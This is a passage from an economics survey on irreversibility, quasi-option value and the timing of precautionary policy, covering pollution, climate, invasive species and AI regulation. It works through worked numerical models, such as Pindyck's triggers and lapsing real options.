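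Ulph and Ulph's result concerns the stock of pollution. Kolstad's *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996) also considers a second stock, the equipment that society builds to control pollution. The stock of pollution may be a reason to emit less until society learns more, while the sunk cost of the equipment is a reason to invest less in it. In Kolstad's model, a society that controls a certain amount of emissions today must control at least as much in the next period, even if it learns in the meantime that the damage is low. Gollier and colleagues observe that this assumption makes precautionary policies the wrong choice in his model.

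The balance depends partly on how reversible the precaution is. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. The balance also depends on the degree of uncertainty. The economists Saphores and Carr found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty about the environment is small, because the two stocks have opposing effects, but found that society should curb emissions immediately when uncertainty is large enough.

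Treich reports that the large climate models of the early 1990s showed only a modest advantage in controlling emissions at once instead of about ten years later. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be because many of these models set γ at 1 and put no limit on later choices, assumptions under which the prospect of learning makes no difference. The models' finding that learning hardly mattered may therefore reflect a convenient choice of formula more than the climate itself.

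### Learning only by going ahead

Most of this work assumes passive learning, in which information arrives with time whatever people do. In active learning, it arrives only if someone adopts the technology, tries the policy or develops the land. Freeman raised this possibility in the 1984 article that disputed Fisher and Hanemann's view on the sign of QOV, and they agreed with him on this point. If a government can learn the consequences of development only by developing, the case for some development becomes stronger.

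They disagreed about how often this happens. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But Fisher and Hanemann argued that in most disputes over wild land, the main unknown is the value of what development would destroy, which researchers can study separately, as in their example of the wild plant. This research costs money and takes organisation, but for the development decision it still counts as passive learning, because the information does not come from developing.

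In the original valley example, with permanent development and passive learning, preserving the whole valley for now was worth 40 and developing it all was worth 38. If the government can learn only by developing, preserving everything is worth just 30, because no news will arrive, and the QOV of holding back is zero. Developing everything is still worth 38. The best plan is to develop a small part and then decide about the rest. If developing 5 percent of the valley is enough to reveal the answer, this plan is worth 39.9.

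Freeman assumed that any development at all would reveal everything, which makes a small trial look very attractive. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the policy depends on how much development it takes to learn something useful. If the government had to develop the whole valley to learn its value, the information would come too late to save any of it.

A small trial is also useful only if its harm stays small, and some activities cannot be tried on a small scale. *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) models people who learn how damaging climate change is from the warming itself. In the model, the best carbon price rises faster than the economy while past warming has been too slight to show how damaging it is, and more slowly once the warming produces information. No country can warm a small part of the atmosphere as a test, so people can get this evidence only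 by suffering the damage it measures.

Precautions can involve active learning too. A government may discover what pollution control costs only by requiring some firms to install it. If it postpones all controls until it knows the cost, it may never find out.

### "Wait, we will learn" and "hold back, we will learn"

People cite the prospect of learning more as a reason to postpone a precaution, but also as a reason to postpone the activity that creates the risk. Either argument is valid only if the information could change the decision and will arrive in time to do so. If a government would ban a chemical whatever the research found, the research is no reason to delay the ban.

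Waiting to learn more is justified only if the precaution has costs that can't be recovered. Otherwise the government could adopt the precaution today and drop it if it proved unnecessary. The harm that builds up during the delay must also be repairable, or at least smaller than the expected waste from a mistaken precaution. And researchers must be able to learn what they need to know without the precaution in place.

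The prospect of learning more justifies holding back now only if the activity is hard to undo and evidence about it can come from somewhere other than the activity itself. Under those conditions, when the choice is all or nothing, the prospect of learning always favours restraint, although other considerations may outweigh it. When people are choosing how much of the activity to do, the argument also requires that better knowledge not make them so much better off later that it makes sense to take more risk today.

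Treich's account of the ozone layer shows how hard these conditions can be to judge at the time. By 1974 scientists knew that chlorine high in the atmosphere could destroy ozone, but countries did not sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting the chemicals responsible, until 1987. Treich accepts that in 1974 a catastrophe seemed unlikely and cutting emissions would surely have cost more than the expected benefit. But that comparison ignored the permanence of the damage, the cost of adjusting later and the likely progress of science. Laboratory research on ozone did not depend on further emissions, which favoured limiting them early. The discovery in 1985 of a hole that had already formed shocked the public. Governments were still able to agree on a response when that evidence came, an ability that both arguments assume.

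## What if the precaution is also hard to undo?

The sunk cost of a precaution is a reason to wait, but preventing permanent damage, which Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", is a reason to act early. Pindyck built several models to compare the two.

### A choice between now and ten years from now

In the simplest model, from 2001, factories release 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant decays each year. A policy that ends emissions permanently costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. In ten years the damage will settle at either $10 or $30 per ton, with equal odds. The interest rate is 4 percent.

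Ending emissions today would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion on average. The net present value is $0.5 billion, so conventional cost-benefit analysis recommends the policy. But a government that waits will adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30, because it is worth its cost only when the damage exceeds $16. Waiting replaces a certain payment of $2 billion today with an even chance of paying it in ten years, which saves $1.330 billion in today's money.

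Waiting also causes $0.824 billion of extra damage from emissions during the ten years. If the damage then proves low, the government never adopts the policy and emissions continue, which adds an expected $0.419 billion. The total of $1.243 billion is less than the saving, so waiting is better by $87 million. The next table shows the results when some of the assumptions change, in billions of dollars.

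| Case | Saving from waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays by 1 percent a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Adopt now |
| Damage settles at $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Damage settles at $0 or $40, and pollutant decays by 1 percent a year | 1.330 | 0.989 | Wait |
| Government can recover 90 percent of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Adopt now |

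When the pollutant decays more slowly, its damage is harder to undo, and the government should act at once. Greater uncertainty favors waiting. If the damage settles at $0 or $40, the case for waiting is much stronger, even though the average is still $20 and the worst case is worse. When the damage proves high, the government ends emissions whether or not it has waited. It regrets having acted early only when the damage proves low, and most of all if the pollutant is harmless. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", because only the good outcome affects the value of waiting.

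In the last row, the government can cancel the policy after ten years and recover most of the cost. Adopting early is then the better choice even though the policy is not fully reversible, and it remains so as long as the government can recover at least about 75 percent of the cost.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, also describes the opposite case. If pollution lasts for decades but the government can relax its limits at any time, the possibility of bad news matters most and justifies stricter limits today. Whether uncertainty favours limiting pollution now or waiting therefore depends on which mistake is harder to correct.

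### How much damage should trigger the policy

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, lets the government act at any time instead of on two fixed dates. The damage per ton, θ, changes by random percentages, so it is harder to predict further ahead. Its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of those changes over a year. The government should end emissions when θ first reaches a trigger, θ*. If θ has no tendency to rise or fall on average, and all emissions enter the environment, the trigger is

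θ* = [γ/(γ − 1)] × k × r × (r + δ), where γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Here k is the cost of permanently ending one ton of annual emissions, r is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which the pollutant decays. Conventional cost-benefit analysis would use k × r × (r + δ) as the trigger, which is $16 with the original figures. Uncertainty multiplies this trigger by γ/(γ − 1), which is always greater than 1.

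| Volatility of damage | Trigger, in dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| 20 percent | 32 |
| 40 percent | 60 |
| 60 percent | 101 |
| 80 percent | 158 |

Damage in the example is currently $20 per ton, so under the conventional rule the government should act today. With volatility of 20 percent, it should wait until damage has risen by more than half. Slower decay of the pollutant lowers this trigger, but even with no decay the trigger would be about $21, so the government should still wait.

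The sunk cost matters so much because adopting the policy commits society to paying for a permanent change in emissions, while waiting another month adds only a month of emissions. Pindyck found the same pattern when he let the government cut emissions gradually, since each cut was still permanent. In one simulation without uncertainty, the government immediately cut emissions from 300,000 tons a year to about 70,000. The first cut was smaller when the damage was more uncertain.

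Pindyck concluded that in this framework greater uncertainty "always leads to greater delay". He defended the assumption that major environmental policies are hard to reverse, but conceded that treating all their costs as sunk may be extreme.

### Why the sunk cost often has the larger effect

Other economists have reached similar results. Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, note that economic irreversibility often has a larger effect than irreversible damage. Most of the evidence comes from models of climate change. In his 2006 survey, Pindyck reports that Kolstad found that only the irreversibility of pollution-control equipment mattered, while Fisher and Narain found that it mattered much more than the persistence of greenhouse gases. In Kolstad's model, temperatures rise slowly enough that society can always correct earlier mistakes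 by cutting emissions slightly more.

The result also depends on how economists model permanent damage. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, object that permanent damage creates no option value in Pindyck's models. It raises the average cost of pollution, which lowers the conventional trigger, but it gives society no reason to pollute less while waiting to learn more. Only the policy has an option value in these models, so uncertainty can only delay it.

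Pommeret and Prieur therefore built a model with both option values. Society chooses how much to pollute, since pollution comes from producing useful things, but it cannot make emissions negative. It can also pay once to bring accumulated pollution down to the level it wants. When uncertainty is greater, society wants less pollution to begin with, but it waits for worse damage before paying for the clean-up.

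The cost of the clean-up determines which irreversibility has the larger effect on pollution. Society pollutes more than a conventional analysis would recommend if the cost is below about $10 per ton, because it can clean up cheaply later, and less if the cost is higher. Pommeret and Prieur used a cost of $27.28 per ton, taken from a well-known climate model, and concluded that a society that ignored both irreversibilities would pollute too much. An expensive clean-up can therefore be a reason both to postpone it and to pollute less in the meantime. Pommeret and Prieur expected the result to be weaker if society could clean up more than once.

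The best time to act also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, study a government that does not know whether the cost of pollution is tending to rise or fall. It watches the cost and cuts emissions once it is confident enough that the trend is upward. Larger random fluctuations lead it to act later on average, as in Pindyck's models, but a stronger possible trend, upward or downward, leads it to act earlier. In *On the Role of Uncertainty in Timing Environmental Policies*, greater volatility brings the policy forward if the amount of pollution and the economic losses it causes tend to rise together, and delays it if they tend to move in opposite directions.

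Models that include a possible catastrophe can also favour earlier action. Pindyck's survey describes one by Clarke and Reed in which a catastrophe permanently destroys all welfare. If its likelihood rises steeply with pollution, society should pollute less now. If its likelihood does not depend on pollution, society should pollute more, because polluting less would not reduce the risk. Pindyck observes that economists have mostly assumed such catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence. He concludes that "research to date does not give us the answer" on whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions quickly or slowly.

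These models select the policy with the best average result. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) instead uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a particular future than the best policy for that future, and seeks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. The largest regrets came from cutting emissions too slowly, especially in futures where warming persistently reduces economic growth. Bad news counts for much more under this rule than in Pindyck's example, so people who agree about the facts may still disagree about whether to wait.

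### Acting before a tipping point

Sims and Finnoff apply the theory to Asian carp, invasive fish that have spread north through the Mississippi River and damaged commercial fisheries. A waterway in Illinois links the river to the Great Lakes, and biologists generally expect that nobody will be able to eradicate the carp once they are established in the lakes. Policies to keep them out have large sunk costs.

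In this model, the outcome depends on two thresholds. The economic threshold is the point where the problem is serious enough to justify the sunk cost of a policy. The environmental threshold is the tipping point after which the damage is irreversible. If the invasion reaches the economic threshold first, the government acts in time. Otherwise, the government is still waiting when the damage becomes permanent. Sims and Finnoff call the damage inevitable in that case, though prevention is ruled out by its cost and is still physically possible.

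Pindyck's triggers can illustrate how uncertainty affects whether a government acts before a tipping point. Suppose pollution becomes permanent once its damage reaches $40 per ton. With volatility of 20 percent, the government acts at $32, before the tipping point, but with volatility of 40 percent it waits until $60, when the pollution is already permanent. A government that knew about the tipping point would account for it and act sooner, unless the policy cost more than avoiding the permanent damage was worth. A government unaware of it could follow Pindyck's rule correctly and still act too late.

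Sims and Finnoff (2016) consider tipping points that occur at a critical level of damage and those that random events trigger. They suggest that disputes over environmental policy persist partly because people disagree about how irreversible the damage is and define precaution differently. In an earlier version of the paper, Sims counts political inflexibility, alongside sunk costs, as a source of economic irreversibility. When legislators cannot easily amend a law, passing it is a bigger commitment than its compliance costs alone indicate, so they have more reason to wait.

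### The regulator's option to wait

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses this reasoning to argue against passing AI laws early. He argues that the law's lag behind fast-changing technology, a common complaint among critics, can be a reason to wait, because a government that changes its rules for every innovation is likely to get some of those rules wrong. In his view, regulators hold a real option, since they can use their authority now or wait until they know more about what needs regulating. He concludes that legislating too soon gives up the value of that flexibility.

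Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and points to consumer protection law, product recalls and cases about algorithmic discrimination. He also argues that speculative risks should be left to the federal government rather than to hurried state laws, and that detecting existential risks is more important than preventing them.

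Pindyck's results support part of this argument. His triggers are highest when costs are sunk and harms are highly uncertain. Compliance spending is largely a sunk cost, and the harms of a new technology are highly uncertain. But not every postponed decision is a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, cites three requirements from earlier work by Adner and Levinthal: a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses and a meaningful decision still to make then.

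A legislature may keep its formal authority over AI but lose the ability to use that authority. Pindyck remarks that environmental policies have large sunk costs "of a political nature", since policies are hard to adopt and hard to change. Rinehart's case for waiting is stronger if bad laws are hard to change, but it is weaker if new laws are hard to adopt, especially if opposition grows as more companies come to depend on the technology. In Pindyck's original ten-year example, a risk of about 15 percent that the government couldn't act later is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

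Existing law reduces the danger only where it covers the harm. A regulator can recall a faulty product, and a court can compensate someone who has suffered discrimination. It is less clear how either could stop a gradual loss of human influence, which can happen without a faulty product or an illegal act.

Waiting also has to produce knowledge that would improve the decision. In Pindyck's model, the government observes the state of the environment perfectly at every moment, which Garcia calls a strong assumption. Regulators have no comparable measure of how much influence people are losing to AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* distinguishes between companies that simply wait and those that pay for a limited trial. Both can see how the technology has advanced before they commit, but only those that run a trial learn how it works in their own organisation. A legislature that neither funds research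 nor requires companies to report anything is closer to the companies that simply wait. Rinehart's emphasis on detection therefore requires someone to monitor the situation, and the warning has to come before the point of no return.

Even a well-informed government must be able to tolerate the harm that occurs while it waits. In Pindyck's example, the ten years of pollution cost $0.824 billion, and waiting is worthwhile because the government knows this figure and can compare it with the saving. Rinehart gives no similar estimate for AI. His point about state and federal laws is about who should act, not how much harm might build up before anyone does.

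Delay can also discourage the investment that Rinehart wants to protect. He acknowledges that companies see the regulator's option as regulatory uncertainty, and often want clear rules for this reason. *Providing Certainty* (2026) analyses this trade-off. A government that keeps its policy flexible can respond to new information, but gives companies a reason to postpone irreversible investments until they know what it will do. Committing to a policy encourages earlier investment but makes the policy harder to adapt later. Rinehart answers that badly designed state laws could be worse than continued uncertainty.

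Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, start from the same theory and reach a more cautious conclusion. They treat an AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Because AI could cause very severe harm, they think policymakers can reasonably err on the side of caution, provided they monitor the results and are willing to reopen their decisions. Rinehart values the option to delay, but the options to revise and abandon a rule exist only once a government has adopted it. If an AI law is easy to repeal, it resembles the last row of Pindyck's table, where acting early is the better choice.

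### Reversibility on both sides

The question is therefore how reversible each choice is. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, criticises the common argument that people lose little by postponing an action that seems good but would be irreversible, since they can always act later. MichaelA replies that both irreversibility and the ability to act later are matters of degree.

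An action's effects can fade on their own, or people can deliberately undo them. MichaelA expects fading to matter more in most cases. Suppose campaigners draw politicians' attention to an issue and later decide that this was a mistake. The politicians may lose interest once the campaign stops, or they might have noticed the issue later anyway, in which case the campaign only made them notice it sooner. Likewise, if a legislature would have passed a similar law three years later, passing it today has a much smaller lasting effect than the law's permanence suggests.

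The ability to act later can shrink too. Delaying an action usually reduces its benefits, and sometimes people miss the only period in which it was politically possible. MichaelA recognises two reasons to wait, which are that better information may arrive and that the action itself may become more beneficial. If neither is likely, or if the expected improvement is smaller than the loss from delay, people should take an action that already looks good.

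For AI law, the case for waiting therefore depends on what the law requires. If developers have to report the results of safety tests, most of the cost is staff time, which they stop paying for when the rule ends. If they have to abandon a product, they cannot recover what they spent on it. Pindyck also distinguishes costs that end with a policy from costs that do not. He adds that companies will probably postpone some of the required spending when they know a policy may be temporary. This makes the policy cheaper to reverse, but it may also achieve less while it is in force.

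MichaelA also suggests trying a smaller version of a risky action, with less to gain but also less to undo. *Radical Optionality* similarly proposes that the government avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building its capacity to regulate later. This plan is consistent with much of Rinehart's case for waiting, but it requires the government to pay for the ability to act later.

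## How does the answer change when the ability to act is shrinking?

Most of the models so far assume that a decision-maker who waits can still act when the information arrives. If that is in doubt, the right choice depends on the probability that they can, and a short calculation shows how high it must be to justify waiting.

### One later chance to act

Suppose a threat has probability p of being real, and if real it would cause a loss of L. A policy with an unrecoverable cost of C would prevent the entire loss. A society can adopt the policy now or wait until it learns whether the threat is real. If it waits, the probability that it can still act is s, its surviving capacity. All amounts are in today's money, and the society cares only about average outcomes.

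Acting now costs C whether or not the threat is real. A society that waits pays nothing if there is no threat. If the threat is real, it pays C if it can still act and loses L if it can't. The average cost of waiting is therefore

p[sC + (1 − s)L].

With invented figures, let p = 0.1, L = 100 and C = 5. Acting now costs 5. If the society is certain to keep its capacity, waiting costs 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If it has an even chance of keeping it, waiting costs 0.1 × (2.5 + 50) = 5.25, slightly more than acting now.

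Setting the two costs equal gives the critical value of s:

s* = (pL − C) / (p(L − C)).

Here s* is 5/9.5, or about 0.53. The society should act now if its surviving capacity is below this value and wait if it is above. If the policy's cost, C, is greater than the average loss it would prevent, pL, the critical value is negative, and the society should not act now however fast its capacity is disappearing. A shrinking capacity can therefore remove the reason to wait only when the policy is already worthwhile.

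The same condition can also express the largest risk of losing its capacity that a waiting society should accept:

1 − s* = [(1 − p)/p] × [C/(L − C)].

The first factor is the odds that the threat is not real, which are 9 to 1 in the example. The second is the policy's cost divided by its net savings if the threat is real, which is 5/95. Multiplying them gives an acceptable risk of about 47 percent. In Pindyck's ten-year pollution example, the corresponding figure was only about 15 percent because waiting had just a small advantage to begin with.

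### What happens to quasi-option value

Adopting the policy is the irreversible step here, so it is delaying the policy that has a QOV. When C is below pL, a society that learned nothing would still adopt the policy later if it could. Learning lets it save C when the threat turns out not to be real, which happens with probability 1 − p. But the information can only change what the society does if it is still able to act. The QOV of delaying the policy is therefore

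QOV = s(1 − p)C.

The quasi-option value and the simple option value, s(pL − C), both shrink in proportion to surviving capacity, s. The policy's net present value, pL − C, stays at 5. As before, the society should act now when the net present value is greater than the sum of the two option values.

| Surviving capacity, s | Average cost of waiting | QOV | Simple option value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
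| 1.0 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 | Wait |
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 4.00 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 2.50 | Act now |
| 0.2 | 8.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Act now |
| 0 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | Act now |

The last row is the now-or-never case, and the rows above it show how the advice changes as capacity falls. The QOV here is only that of postponing the policy. Holding back the activity that creates the threat would have its own QOV.

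### What the critical value depends on

The model assumes that a society that waits will find out for certain whether the threat is real. If the society notices a real threat only with probability h, and otherwise does nothing, it acts in time with probability hs, so hs replaces s in the formula for the cost of waiting. For example, if it has an 80 percent chance of noticing the threat, then an 80 percent chance of agreeing on a response, and then an 80 percent chance of carrying it out, its chance of acting in time is only 51 percent, which is below the critical value of 53 percent.

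The result also depends heavily on the size of the assumed loss, L. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, s* rises to about 0.95, and the society should act now if it has even a 5 percent chance of losing its capacity. Someone who describes the threat as ten times worse can therefore justify immediate action with very little evidence of decline. But if the larger loss is also ten times less likely, with p at 0.01, s* is about 0.50, close to where it started, so an argument based on an enormous loss also needs a credible estimate of its probability.

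Harm during the wait also raises the critical value, s*. If a real threat would cause damage of 10 before the society learned that it was real, and acting now would prevent that damage too, s* would be 0.63 instead of 0.53. The possibility that early action fails or takes the wrong form would lower s*.

The cost of waiting depends on how likely the society is to keep its capacity to act if the threat is real, because otherwise it has nothing to do. Suppose it will certainly keep its capacity if there is no threat, but has only a 30 percent chance of keeping it if there is one. The society should act now because of that 30 percent figure, even though its overall chance of keeping its capacity is 93 percent. This matters for gradual disempowerment, since the loss of capacity would be part of the threat itself. A forecast that society will probably remain able to act may mostly reflect the belief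 that the threat isn't real.

### An option that can lapse at any time

In practice, news arrives gradually and a society could lose its capacity to act at any moment. Economists have studied this situation for companies. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* includes the case of an innovator whose project could suddenly become worthless if a rival releases a better or cheaper version. The innovator should invest when the project's value reaches a certain multiple of its cost, and that risk lowers the multiple.

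The same mathematics applies to a policy if the society can adopt it at any time until the option lapses. The symbols are:

- V, the average loss that the policy would prevent if the society adopted it today, which changes as news arrives;
- v, the yearly volatility of V;
- r, the interest rate;
- d, the benefit lost through each year of delay, as a share of V, so that V grows by r − d a year on average;
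- k, the rate at which the option lapses, so that the chance of losing it in any one month is about k/12.

The society should act once V reaches

[b/(b − 1)] × C,

where b is the positive root of

½v²b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − (r + k) = 0.

*The Value and Timing of Shared Real Options with Random Maturity* (Pereira and Armada, 2003) derives this trigger for a firm that will lose its opportunity when the next competitor enters the market. The trigger is the same as for an option that lasts forever, except that k is added to the interest rate in the last term. A benefit that arrives after t years is worth e^(−rt) times what it would be worth today, and the option survives that long with probability e^(−kt). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(r+k)t), so a risk of losing the option has the same effect as greater impatience. *Evaluating the occurrence and disappearance of real options* (Nishihara, 2010)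 proves this and lists new regulations, political changes and natural disasters among the possible causes of a lapse. The proof requires the lapse to be independent of V. If society tends to lose its capacity to act just as the threat becomes more serious, waiting is worth less than the formula implies.

For an illustration, let r and d both be 0.04 and v be 0.2, which is about the volatility of the stock market.

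| Lapse rate, k | Average time until the option lapses | b | Trigger, as a multiple of cost | Value of the option when V equals a cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 2 | 2.00 | 25 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 years | 3 | 1.50 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 4 | 1.33 | 11 |
| 1.76 | 7 months | 10 | 1.11 | 4 |

A society that is sure of keeping its capacity to act should wait until the policy's benefits are twice its cost. A society that expects to lose that capacity in five years on average should act once the benefits exceed the cost by a third. If the benefits are currently 1.6 times the cost, the first society should wait and the second should act immediately.

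The trigger keeps falling as k rises but never reaches 1. When the benefits are only just above the cost, acting brings almost no net gain, so the society loses little by waiting longer, and it may learn that the threat is more serious. Even a rapid decline therefore doesn't justify every policy whose average benefits exceed its cost. In the first model, the trigger is exactly 1 when s is zero, because the society is then certain to lose its capacity before it learns anything. With a lapse rate, there is always some chance that the option will last until news arrives.

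### Warnings and windows

The ability to act may disappear in visible steps instead of all at once. Pereira and Armada's full model describes a market with room for a fixed number of firms. A firm that delays can see the places being taken, and it loses its chance when the last one is gone. The fewer places remain, the sooner it should invest.

Suppose the society in the illustration loses its capacity in two steps, each arriving at a rate of 0.08 a year, so that losing it completely takes 25 years on average. The society should act when benefits reach 1.88 times the cost if neither step has happened, and 1.5 times if the first one has. If it could instead lose everything in a single step, also after 25 years on average, it should act at 1.64 times the cost from the start. A society can wait longer if it will get a warning, provided it recognises the warning when it comes.

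Opportunities can also be rare without disappearing for good. A crisis or a change of government may make a law possible for a few months, after which its supporters have to wait for the next chance. Nishihara, in *Real options with illiquidity of exercise opportunities*, studies a firm that can invest only at random times, and finds that such a firm should accept a lower return than one that can invest whenever it likes. With the figures above and no risk of a permanent lapse, a society that gets a chance every five years on average should use it if the benefits are at least 1.5 times the cost. If chances come every twelve and a half years on average, 1.33 times is enough. As chances become rarer, the rule approaches the conventional one of acting whenever the benefits exceed the cost.

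### Deadlines, rising costs and falling effectiveness

If the risk of losing the option is constant, the trigger is the same every year, because the outlook is the same each year. With a known deadline, the trigger falls as the date approaches, and on the last day the society should act if the benefits exceed the cost at all. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* gives the example of a patent, which expires on a known date, and notes that there is usually no exact formula for such cases, so analysts have to work backwards from the deadline with a computer.

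If a response takes several steps, the real deadline may come much earlier than the official one. *Multiple Stopping and Exercise Boundaries for American Put Options* (Ano, 2026) studies a financial option that its holder can use several times, with a compulsory gap between uses. Each use has its own last date, and the option may suddenly lose value when one of these dates passes. Suppose a government has to pass a law, set up an agency and then enforce the rules, with at least two years between steps. If it will lose the power to do any of this in ten years, it has to pass the law within six. In Ano's model, a holder who misses the first date loses only one use, but a government that needs all three steps would lose the whole response, even though it would still have the power to act for another four years.

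Action can also remain possible but become more expensive or less effective. The next table uses the same figures as before to compare each form of decline at 4 percent a year.

| What changes each year | Trigger, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 |
| Society has a 4 percent chance of losing the ability to act | 1.64 |
| The cost of acting rises by 4 percent | 1.50 |
| The effectiveness of acting falls by 4 percent | 1.39 |

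These differences come from what the society could lose by waiting a year. Under the risk of a lapse, it stands to lose 4 percent of its net gain, V − C. When the cost rises, it loses 4 percent of C, and when effectiveness falls, it loses 4 percent of V. As long as the benefits are less than twice the cost, V − C is the smallest of the three quantities and V is the largest.

Even a steep decline in effectiveness leaves some reason to wait. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, a firm that expects its project to lose 25 percent of its value within a year may still do best to wait until its value exceeds its cost by as much as 20 percent.

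The comparison changes when the possible loss is far larger than the cost of acting, as in the first model. If the society is certain to be able to act later, the cost can rise tenfold, from 5 to 50, before acting now becomes the better choice, because the society would pay the higher cost only if the threat proved real and would still avoid a loss of 100. But it should act now if late action would prevent less than 55 percent of that loss. A society that faces a small chance of a very large loss should therefore worry less about the cost of late action than about whether it will be possible and effective.

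A society may also lose only one of several possible responses. Nishihara's 2010 paper considers a firm that can choose between two projects, one of which may disappear. The firm should be readier to invest than if both were safe, but less ready to take up the vulnerable project than if it had no alternative. The paper also considers a firm with one project that may later gain a second. The possible gain is a reason to wait, and in the numerical examples it raises the value of the option by up to almost half, which is more than the possible loss changes it. The urgency of acting therefore depends on which new responses may become available as well as which existing ones may be lost.

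### A tipping point in an unknown place

The analysis so far has assumed that the society knows how quickly its capacity is declining, but it may instead be approaching a tipping point without knowing where that point is. Martimort and Guillouet (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, model a society that benefits from a risky technology. Each use of the technology brings the society closer to a tipping point, beyond which an irreversible catastrophe becomes more likely. Nothing the society does later can lower that risk.

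If the society knows where the tipping point is, it limits its use of the technology before reaching it, to delay the crossing. After the crossing, restraint achieves nothing, so the society uses the technology as much as the immediate benefits justify. It behaves in much the same way if it doesn't know where the tipping point is but would notice the crossing at once, holding back for as long as it knows it hasn't crossed.

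The difficult case is when the society crosses the tipping point without anyone noticing. It would like to commit to low future use, but it keeps revising its plans and using more than it intended. Over time, its use approaches the level it would choose if its actions had no effect on the risk. A cap that nobody can change for a fixed period might prevent this. Martimort and Guillouet give the example of Switzerland, which voted in 2017 to ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for four years. They find that such a cap is worthwhile when the society is unlikely to reach the tipping point early on, because it would otherwise be tempted to increase its use too quickly.

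This result is fragile. In a 2019 draft of the same paper, Guillouet and Martimort concluded that a cap of this kind is never the best policy, because it stops people from using information that arrives while it is in force. The two versions describe the same problem, and both find that the society has trouble keeping to its plans, but they differ on whether a rigid rule is better than no commitment at all.

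An unknown tipping point doesn't always strengthen the case for precaution, either. In this model, people have a reason to hold back only if they think they may not have crossed it yet. Someone who argues that society has almost certainly lost its capacity to act already is giving people a reason to stop trying, unless early action could still achieve something.

### When to fight an invasive species

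Economists have worked out the timing problem in most detail for invasive species. An invader keeps spreading while officials decide what to do, and nobody knows in advance how much damage it will cause. Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, estimated how fast and how irregularly five species had spread in the past, then calculated when a government should start a policy to slow each one.

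To isolate the effect of the spread, they assumed that each of the five species has spread half a kilometre, could eventually spread 1,784 kilometres, and initially does $5,000 of damage. The damage grows faster than the species' range. The next table shows the results for a policy that the government can never cancel, such as releasing a predator. The waiting times are the distance divided by the average speed.

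| Species | Average spread, in km a year | How far it should spread before the policy starts | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bighead carp | 9 | 405 km | 47 years |
| Japanese beetle | 9 | 350 km | 39 years |
| Silver carp | 18 | 424 km | 23 years |
| Muskrat | 22 | 442 km | 20 years |
| Cereal leaf beetle | 87 | Less than 1 km | None |

For the four slower species, the government should wait for decades before acting, because little damage builds up while it learns. The cereal leaf beetle would cover 400 kilometres in less than five years, so the government should act at once and cut its rate of spread by about 80 percent. If the government is also uncertain how quickly damage will grow as a species spreads, it should wait longer for the slower species but still act immediately against the cereal leaf beetle. For the Japanese beetle, the distance it spreads before the government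 acts rises from 350 to as much as 526 kilometres.

Sims and colleagues summarise this by saying that waiting can be right when an invasion is slow and fairly predictable, but not when it is fast and unpredictable. Speed seems to explain more of the difference than predictability does. The cereal leaf beetle is the only fast species of the five, and its spread varies the most in absolute terms but the least relative to its speed.

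Reversibility matters even more than speed. If the government can cancel the policy later and recover part of its cost, it should act immediately against all five species, though usually with a milder policy. Quarantines can be reversed in this way, and Sims and colleagues think most other control measures can too. They conclude that waiting is hard to justify except for steps such as releasing a predator or permanently separating two river systems.

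The model leaves out one way the ability to act declines, which is that a species becomes harder to eradicate as it spreads. In the model, the cost of the policy depends on how far the species could eventually spread, but not on how far it has already spread, so acting late is no more expensive than acting early. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, collected data on 136 campaigns against invasive plants, invertebrates and plant diseases. About half succeeded, but only 32 percent of national campaigns did, and local campaigns did better than regional or national ones. The paper also cites research on six forest moths in New Zealand, which found that the cost of eradication rose strongly with the area affected.

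Of four suspected factors, only the size of the infestation had a clear effect on whether campaigns succeeded. The time between the species' arrival or detection and the start of the campaign made no significant difference, and neither did having a plan ready. This fits the idea that the harm from delay depends on how far the species spreads in the meantime, which may be a long way or hardly at all. But authorities had reacted within a year in 74 percent of the campaigns, so there were few slow reactions to compare. The researchers also counted unfinished campaigns as failures, which may exaggerate the effect of size if large campaigns take longer.

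A second study by the same group, *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012), gives more support to acting quickly. It examined 173 campaigns with statistical methods that can detect thresholds and handle missing data. It found that starting within four years of noticing the problem, and before the infestation passed a critical size, could substantially increase the chance of success. It could not test the effects of money, staff or public support because so few campaigns had recorded them.

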